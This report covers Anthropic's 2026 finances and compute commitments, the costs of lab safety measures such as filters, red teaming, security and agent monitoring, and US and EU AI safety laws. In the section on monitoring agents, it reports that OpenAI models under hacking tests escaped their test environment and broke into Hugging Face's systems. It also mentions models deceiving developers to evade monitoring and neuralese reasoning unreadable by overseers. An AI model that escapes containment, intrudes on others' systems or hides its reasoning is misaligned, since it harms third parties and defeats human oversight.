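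Many of the other contracts are much stricter. Some have take-or-pay terms, under which Anthropic pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion combined value of seven large contracts cannot be cancelled.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less, about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, Kahn reports. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap. In April, Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much computing capacity. The size of Anthropic's own commitments suggests that Amodei has since become more confident about demand, or more worried about running short of capacity.

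Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and a credit line, Nolan reports. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The price was above the $70 to $78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders were offering only about 3% of the shares listed in the amendment.

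### Reasons to doubt the growth

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers two explanations, though one quarter of data is not enough to tell which is right. Revenue may keep growing exponentially after a weaker quarter, in which case Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments. Alternatively, demand for its coding tools may be close to saturation, in which case it could struggle to pay for them.

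Some customers are unhappy with what they got for their money. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI, according to Axios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. But the number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic grew from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Both figures measure growth over a full year, though, so they would be high even if spending had levelled off in the final month.

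Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on users' dislike of several versions of Opus and on OpenAI's impressive competing model, Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. This is a plausible reply on saturation, but it supports the sceptics' complaint about short model lifetimes. If a few disappointing releases can slow growth this much, Anthropic has to keep outdoing its competitors' models every few months. High retention suggests that customers will wait through a weak model or two, but it is less clear that they would wait a year.

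Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* argues that expensive tokens drive customers away while cheap ones cut revenue, and that a company with no other business can't avoid this problem. But the problem exists only if lower prices don't bring in enough extra use to make up for the lost revenue, and so far they have not stopped growth. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion.

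### If revenue stopped growing

Anthropic would need about $526 billion to cover its costs from October 2026 to the end of 2030 if it pays the $447.5 billion of commitments, needs no other computing, and keeps its other cash costs at $18.5 billion a year, or about $79 billion over the 17 quarters. This simple calculation assumes that its revenue moves to a new level in October 2026 and stays there throughout the period.

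The liquidity at the end of September and the money from the share sale add up to about $228 billion. The last column shows how much of that would remain, ignoring interest, tax and any new fundraising.

| Annual revenue until the end of 2030 | Shortfall over the period | Left from $228 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $51 billion (a quarter below the Q3 rate) | $310 billion | −$82 billion |
| $68 billion (the Q3 rate) | $238 billion | −$10 billion |
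| $100 billion | $101 billion | $127 billion |
| $124 billion | none | $228 billion |

If its revenue never grew again, Anthropic could pay its bills until late 2030, much longer than the size of the commitments suggests. To break even over the whole period, it would need average revenue of about $124 billion a year, or 1.8 times the third-quarter rate. It could reach that average if revenue grew for two more quarters as it did in the last one, then stayed flat.

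If growth stalled, the shortfall would be only about $20 billion in the first year. After September 2027, the committed payments average about $116 billion a year, and the shortfall would jump to $67 billion a year. Management could therefore spend the first year hoping for growth to return while the options for cutting costs ran out.

The result also depends on the contracts' terms. If Anthropic could avoid 24% of the payments due before 2031, the same share as in the whole $895.4 billion, it would save about $107 billion and still have almost $100 billion at the end of 2030. If a third of the payments not counted in that total also came due by then, they would use up $50 billion to $58 billion of what was left.

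A real stall would probably be worse than calculated here. Employees paid partly in shares might ask for cash if the share price fell. Competitors with spare capacity would probably cut prices, and investors would be slower to provide more money. According to MarketWatch, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That 11% fall seems too small for a company that might by then have spent most of its reserves.

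OpenAI would have less time. At its third-quarter rate, its adjusted operating loss is about $44 billion a year. If its revenue stayed flat, it would have to find roughly that much every year even if its costs stopped rising.

Some of the losses from a stall would fall on other companies. According to Epoch AI, investors lent $34.5 billion to finance Google-designed chips for Anthropic. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which made the borrowing cheaper. For the other $4.5 billion, the lenders depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

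## What do safety measures add to a lab's costs?

No frontier lab publishes its total spending on safety. The published figures cover single measures, such as one company's filters or one week of research computing, and can't be meaningfully added because they are percentages of different things. They suggest that safety costs Anthropic at least a few percent of its revenue, though this estimate is rough.

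Safety research staff and security are fixed costs for the whole company, testing costs recur with each new model, and filters and monitoring cost more as use grows. A safeguard can also make a model less useful, and that loss never appears in the accounts as an expense.

### Safety researchers and stolen models

The salaries of safety researchers, who study how models go wrong and how to correct or contain them, are often a small part of the cost of safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). If each member cost $1 million a year, the team cost $25 million a year. Giving it 1% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget for 2024 would have cost $50 million. The number of safety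 researchers at a lab is therefore a poor guide to its safety spending.

Security is a lab's other large company-wide cost. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker could get hold of the weights. It proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs, and the fifth a top-priority operation by one of the most capable governments.

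To reach RAND's higher security levels, a lab has to keep the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, give fewer employees access and restrict the software that can touch them. RAND defines the levels by the kind of attacker a lab could stop, not by price, and no lab publishes what it spends on reaching them. Part of the cost is lost staff time, which would be hard to find even in a lab's own accounts. If 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year lose 2% of their time to access controls, the lab loses $20 million of work a year.

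Labs may have to secure more than their model weights. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's proposal for US regulation, calls for frontier developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company. This covers far more machines and people than protecting the weights alone, so it could cost much more.

### Testing each model

Before a release, a lab tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it might act outside its developer's control. Anthropic proposes that every frontier developer publish a summary of such tests, issue regular reports on its overall risk, and have at least one independent evaluator review both. Anthropic does not estimate the cost of any of these measures.

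Staff hours give a rough idea of the scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper about filters against misuse, describes thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to get past a safeguard so that the lab can fix it. Assuming 3,000 hours at $200 an hour, the labour would cost $600,000, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $694 million training run. A full set of tests covers more than one safeguard and also requires engineers and computing. But even if it cost a hundred times as much, it would add less than 9% to the cost of that training run, and a much smaller percentage to the research budget behind it.

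Anthropic has since automated some of this work. It runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses and have had hundreds of participants. In October 2026 it finished an automated system intended to find at least as much as all those participants combined, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Once a lab has paid to build such a system, testing the next model should mostly require computing time, which makes frequent testing cheaper.

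Outside evaluators are also becoming a permanent expense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Labs pay the evaluators who inspect them, and *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (The Business Index, 2026) asks whether evaluators can stay independent under that arrangement.

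There seem to be no published fees for evaluators' work. If a lab hosted 30 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, it would pay $15 million a year, or about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A lab could lose far more if the evaluators found a problem that delayed a release.

### Filtering customers' requests

Misuse filters are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that read a conversation and block it if it appears dangerous.

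The two filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one for the customer's request and one for the model's answer, added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. Anthropic had already reduced this overhead by building the filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure also assumes an efficient setup with caching, so a less efficient setup would have added more.

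A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared that design with three newer ones. The first replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and answer together. The second screened every conversation with a filter that uses little computing and sent only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. In the third, meant for production use, the initial filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing.

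The production version used about one-fortieth as much computing as the single filter. The 23.7% overhead was for the original pair, so this reduction can't be applied to it directly. If the single filter used one to two times as much computing as the pair, the new overhead would be about 0.6% to 1.2%.

A short calculation shows how two stages can save so much:

Overhead = cost of the cheap filter + share of conversations passed on × cost of the expensive filter

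Suppose the cheap filter adds 0.5% to serving costs, and the expensive one adds 25% to the cost of serving each conversation it checks. If the cheap filter sends 2% of conversations to the expensive one, the total overhead is 1% (0.5% + 2% × 25%). If the cheap filter were badly tuned and sent half of them, the overhead would be 13%.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. A 23.7% overhead on that amount would be $569 million, and a 1% overhead would be $24 million. The difference is more than half of the $974 million operating profit Anthropic made in its best quarter. The actual cost is uncertain because a lab may filter only some of its models and may need several filters for different dangers.

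If most labs can copy the 2026 design, filters alone probably need less than 4% of a lab's computing, but some people outside the labs still assume that filters are expensive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs publish how they divide their computing, and gives an invented example in which filters use 4% of the total and customers use 21%. In that example, filters add about a fifth to the cost of serving, which is close to the overhead of the 2025 system.

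### Monitoring the lab's own agents

Labs also use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and these agents can do damage before any customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

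The total cost depends on how much work OpenAI monitors, which it has not disclosed. Over a full year, the monitoring would cost $1 billion if it covered a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion of computing for 2026, and $5 billion if it covered half. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring. Since the company loses about as much as it earns, its investors are in effect paying.

A 20% overhead for monitoring is high compared with that of Anthropic's newer filters, but monitors and filters do different jobs. A misuse filter looks for a few kinds of dangerous content, while a monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions makes sense. An agent may take hundreds of steps where a chatbot gives one answer. Monitoring may become cheaper as filters did, if labs send only suspicious activity to an expensive model. But labs will also have more agents to monitor, so their total spending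 on monitoring could rise even if the percentage overhead falls.

### Refused requests and weaker models

A filter sometimes blocks a harmless request. The 2025 system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from free and paying users of Claude. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% lower or higher. The 2026 production system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

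The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 figure is an increase measured on a sample, while the 2026 figure comes from the first week of real use. Some of the refused requests were also probably dangerous, and so correctly refused. Even so, the newer system appears to have both lower computing costs and fewer mistaken refusals, so a lab doesn't always have to choose between them.

A lab loses little in fees from refused requests. If it handles a billion requests a year at 5 cents each, a refusal rate of 0.05% loses it $25,000 out of $50 million. The danger is that refusals fall heavily on a few customers. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals are among them. Biologists would then see 5% of their requests refused at the newer rate of 0.05%, and 38% at the older rate of 0.38%. A biotechnology company might tolerate 5%, but at 38% it would probably take all its business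 elsewhere.

Safeguards can also make a model perform worse. Larsen and Dean give the example of a lab that avoids "neuralese", which is reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. Neuralese might be more efficient, but people couldn't read it to check what the model was planning. A lab that forbids it may need more computing to get the same result. Nobody outside the labs knows how much more, and a lab that has never trained a model that uses neuralese may not know either.

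Anthropic is in a better position to measure the effect of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards because it sells the same underlying model with them, as Fable 5.2, and without them, as Mythos 5.2. It could give both versions the same work and compare the results. Both have the same token prices, so the prices don't measure the difference in usefulness.

### What labs have disclosed about their shares

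OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending when it announced the Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that much. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Most said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%.

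The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. It also referred only to the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI soon had far more. If its computing tripled every year, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full and still have been using less than 1% of its computing on the problem by July 2026.

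The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned just before OpenAI disbanded it and moved the remaining members to other parts of the company. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August. Some safety work presumably continued in other teams, where an outsider would find it even harder to count.

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI itself used about 12%. Anthropic's research computing cost roughly $7 billion to $8 billion in the first half of the year. If the July share was typical, safety work accounted for $420 million to $480 million of that, or just under 3% of revenue. The estimate excludes salaries, security, outside evaluators and the filters that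 run on customers' requests.

One week may not be typical, especially if a large training run had just started or finished. Anthropic expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to report computing partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to research. A lab can call almost any employee a safety researcher, so headcounts are harder to verify than records of what its chips ran.

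No equivalent figure exists for staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean 5% or 40%.

### What else the chips could have done

A lab's accounts record safety computing at the price of the chips. When chips are scarce, the real cost may be higher, because the lab could have used them for something else. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 for each dollar. If it had no spare chips and took some from customers, each dollar of safety computing might cost it several dollars of revenue. The loss would probably be less than $6.80, since a sensible lab would turn away its least valuable requests first.

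A lab can take chips for safety work from research on more capable models instead of from serving customers. It then loses no revenue today, but its next model arrives later or is weaker. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice from the point of view of a regulator who wants to limit both catastrophes and the loss of services to customers. The better source of chips depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid progress ends. If they would gain a lot, delay does more harm, and the extra chips for safety should come from those serving customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research too.

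Gan's answer depends on assumptions about future models that nobody can check yet, and a lab cares about its profits as well as its customers. But any attempt to price safety work has the same difficulty. Using a chip for an hour at night, when it would otherwise be idle, costs a lab almost nothing, while using it for an hour at the busiest time of day may lose it a sale.

### What should count as safety spending?

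Much of what makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Security that keeps out foreign spies also keeps out competitors. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database mostly protects the database's owner, though it also protects the public in a small way.

Larsen and Dean would count all research computing that has any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, which gives a low figure for safety. The rule makes sense because they want to limit capabilities research, and labs would otherwise relabel it as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take the same approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* because they think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification. They would rather label some harmless work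 as capabilities than let real capabilities work go uncounted. A lab that wants to impress the public has the opposite incentive, to count everything that makes its models safer as safety work.

The table shows how much the choice of definition can change the total safety cost for a hypothetical lab with revenue of $20 billion. The narrow definition counts only spending that has no other use for the lab, while the broad one counts all spending that reduces risk.

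| Annual spending, in millions | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' pay | $100 | $100 |
| Computing for research that doesn't improve the product | $320 | $320 |
| Training the model to be honest and follow instructions | $0 | $400 |
| Security | $100 | $300 |
| Testing, outside evaluators and risk reports | $80 | $220 |
| Filters on customers' requests | $40 | $200 |
| Monitoring of the lab's own agents | $0 | $160 |
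| **Total** | **$640** | **$1,700** |
| **Share of revenue** | **3.2%** | **8.5%** |

For security, the narrow total includes only the extra cost of stopping a hostile government, because any company with valuable secrets would pay for the rest. It includes the filter that screens for biological weapons but not those that catch fraud and spam. It counts monitoring as zero because monitoring also stops agents from damaging the lab's own code. Each of these choices is debatable, and the broad total is more than two and a half times the narrow one.

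To find the cost of safety requirements, one would have to subtract from either total what the lab would have spent without them. Suppose the invented lab already pays outside evaluators $20 million a year, and a new law then requires labs to hire them. The law adds nothing to this lab's costs, although both columns include the $20 million. A competitor that had never hired evaluators would have to start paying the whole amount.

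An accident also changes what a lab would do voluntarily. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would probably have wanted better monitoring even if neither its policies nor the law required it, if only to avoid being sued the next time. Counting its whole 20% overhead as a cost of safety requirements would therefore overstate that cost.

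## What does the law require of labs and startups, and what does compliance cost?

AI safety laws mostly require frontier labs to publish how they manage risk and to report serious accidents. The largest labs already did much of this voluntarily, so the laws probably add little to their costs. A startup that only uses a lab's model has few duties, but one that sells a product for a sensitive purpose such as hiring will have many more, and complying could cost it a noticeable share of its revenue.

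### Which companies the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act and two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all cover models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. Most duties under the state laws apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

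| Law | Training operations | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | None | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
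| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If 10²⁷ operations cost $694 million, 10²³ cost about $69,000, 10²⁵ cost $6.9 million and 10²⁶ cost $69 million. These costs would be about four times as high on an older chip. The EU's lower threshold therefore applies to models from quite small companies, while few companies other than frontier labs are likely to reach the states' threshold.

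Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### What labs have to do

In the EU, the provider of any general-purpose model must document it and comply with copyright law. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if more than 10²⁵ operations were used to train it (BCLP, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, 2025). The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the risk of losing control of the model, according to the European Commission.

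The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office sent its first formal questions on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

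The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

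New York copied most of this almost word for word, as the amended text from the New York State Senate shows. A lab that complies in California therefore has most of the paperwork it needs for New York. The main differences are that New York requires large developers to register and help pay the regulator's costs, and that it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days.

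Both states define such incidents narrowly. Most definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a hacking test could well fall outside both states' definitions.

A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

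For a lab of Anthropic's size, only the EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter financially. At 3% of annualised third-quarter revenue, it would be about $2 billion, while California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. New York's governor negotiated down the law's original fines of $10 million and $30 million, Mondaq reports, but even those would have been small for Anthropic. A lab may care more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, and New York's attorney general has set up a unit to bring such cases, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

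### Federal rules and pre-emption

The US federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary. According to Lawfare, the executive order behind it calls for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the framework covers. The government also has compulsory powers, which it used in June to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

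Congress could replace the state laws through pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems by November 4, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, so labs still have to comply with each state's law.

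A federal law might also be much stricter. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

### When a startup has duties of its own

A startup can acquire legal duties by substantially changing a model, selling a product for a use the EU classes as high-risk, or agreeing to them in a contract with a lab.

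Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, and that the new provider's duties are limited to documenting its changes. To reach the one-third threshold for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a startup would have to spend about $231 million on computing.

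The threshold can be far lower if the startup doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. According to Freshfields, the threshold is then one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. That much compute costs about $2.3 million in the first case and $23,000 in the second. A startup that does a lot of reinforcement learning on an open-weight model could therefore become a provider because the original developer never disclosed the model's training compute.

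A lab's contract can require a startup to check its users and keep records, even if no statute does. The startup's own customers may also ask for evidence of safety. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the law to affect most businesses through such checks on suppliers, since it does not regulate those businesses directly. A startup that breaks its contract with a lab risks losing access to the model, which could hurt it more than a fine.

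Suppose a startup sells a customer-service chatbot to shops in France and California, and sends every question to a lab's model through an API. According to PPC Land, the lab remains responsible for the model, while the startup is responsible for the chatbot. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the startup because it has not trained a frontier model.

The startup's main new duty comes from the AI Act's transparency rules. According to Reed Smith, these have applied since August 2, 2026 to AI that interacts directly with people or generates synthetic content. The startup must make sure shoppers know they are talking to a machine. If its product also generates text or images, it may have to mark them as artificial. Products already on sale in August had until December 2 to add this marking. A notice in the chat window may take an afternoon to add, but marking every output reliably could take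 an engineer several weeks.

Another startup fine-tunes an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal documents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this fine-tuning takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations and costs about $420. That much computation is less than 2% of the lowest fallback threshold that could apply to the startup.

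The startup would probably also fall outside the state laws, even if the original model took 10²⁷ operations to train, because both laws define a frontier developer by the computing that the company itself used or intends to use. Cognition, with annualised revenue of close to $900 million, may already have enough revenue to count as a large developer, but it would also have to use more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. If the legal startup sells its product in Europe, it has the same transparency duties as the chatbot company.

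**A hiring tool.** A startup that uses a lab's API to rank job applicants has far more to do, even though it has not changed the model. The EU classes software that analyses CVs as high-risk (Euronews, 2025). The startup will have to document how the system works, manage its quality and risks, check its data, and design it so a person can oversee the results. Some customers will also have to assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it.

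These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble producing the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. Hiring tools on sale before the new date will be exempt until someone substantially modifies them. This gives startups a reason to launch early, but a product that changes models every few months may not keep the exemption for long. It is unclear whether switching to a newer model would count as a substantial modification.

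### Paperwork and product changes

The best-known estimates of what the rules for high-risk systems cost are from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. A supporting study by the research organisation CEPS and two consultancies put the cost higher, at €29,277, or 17% of the system's value.

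The study listed the tasks in each requirement, estimated how long they would take and multiplied the time by €32 an hour, adding other expenses where necessary. Documentation and information for users came to €8,017, about a quarter of the total. The other €21,260 was for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which mostly involve changes to the product.

The 17% is best read as an upper limit, because a careful startup would test its hiring tool for accuracy even without a law. But €32 an hour is too little to pay a lawyer or a good software engineer. At three times that rate, the paperwork alone would cost about €24,000.

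The study also estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Together with the €29,277, a startup selling one hiring tool would initially pay €222,000 to €359,000. That is 11% to 18% of annual revenue for a startup with €2 million in sales, but less than 2% for one with €20 million.

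These are old figures for an average system, and the EU has since made compliance easier for smaller companies. Orrick reports that they can use simplified documentation and less demanding quality management. The law also limits their fines. The 2026 changes extended this help to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either revenue of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million, so a startup could grow quite large before losing it.

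The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to cover the state's full cost of administering the law, each paying a proportionate share. If that cost were $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.003% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A lab that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes.

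A lab also needs people to write its frameworks and reports. Twenty lawyers and engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue. Changes to the product can cost far more. If a lab promises in its framework to run a filter on every request, it has to keep doing so, because breaking its own framework is a violation in both states. That promise is voluntary, though, and the law may lead the lab to promise less next time.

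### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A rule for startups can change how much labs spend on safety, even if it doesn't apply to labs. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. The last two correspond roughly to a lab and a downstream startup. They act in this order:

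1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab, the startup or both.
2. The lab and the startup agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The lab chooses how safe to make the model, or withdraws.
4. The startup chooses how much safety to add, or withdraws.
5. The product earns revenue, and they divide it.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue is equal to it, so customers pay more for safer products. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which means that each improvement costs more than the last:

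Lab's profit = lab's share × final safety − (lab's safety)²

Startup's profit = startup's share × final safety − (safety added by the startup)²

If the lab and the startup divide revenue equally and there is no regulation, the lab does best by making the model's safety 0.25, and the startup adds another 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps about 0.19.

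Suppose the regulator now requires the startup to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The rule lowers the product's safety by a fifth, because the lab can now spend nothing, knowing that the startup has to make up the difference. The startup earns 0.20 and spends 0.16, which leaves it 0.04, much less than before but better than withdrawing. The lab keeps its whole 0.20, slightly more than it made without the rule.

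| Minimum level of safety | Lab's safety | Final safety | Lab's profit | Startup's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Startup 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Startup 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lab 0.50, startup 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum has no effect, because the lab earns more by investing as before. A higher minimum makes the product safer, though it can leave the startup with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs have this form and each company gets part of the revenue, some weak rule backfires however they divide it. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the lab takes a larger share.

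Regulating both companies can leave both better off. Each wants the other to invest more, but the startup moves last and has no reason to keep a promise to invest more. A legal minimum makes that promise credible. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The economic model's most important assumption is that a startup can replace the safety work a lab leaves out. That is plausible for a hiring tool, where the startup can test for biased rankings and correct them. It is much less plausible for an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, since a startup with only API access can't retrain it. The economic model also includes just one lab, which faces no competition if it cuts its safety work. Finally, it assumes that the lab and the startup share revenue, but most startups pay a lab by the token. A lab paid by the token gains less directly when a startup's product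 becomes more valuable, so it might behave differently.

The result is therefore a warning about how rules are designed, not a forecast. US state laws put their duties on labs, so they don't create this problem. The laws also don't set a minimum level of safety, since each lab writes its own framework. From December 2027, the EU will regulate both labs and the startups that sell high-risk products, which is closer to the arrangement that works best in the model. But the benefit depends on how demanding each group's duties are.

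### The laws that labs propose

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that US law should include at least five elements:

- risk assessments for frontier models
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the labs
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI
- measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole

The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The first three elements would mostly add to work that Anthropic already does, but the last two would delay labs, and lost time is harder to make up than lawyers are to hire.

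Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. Labs that comply could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, but objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful management can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. If he is right, a law modelled on them would make labs pay for measures that don't solve the problem.

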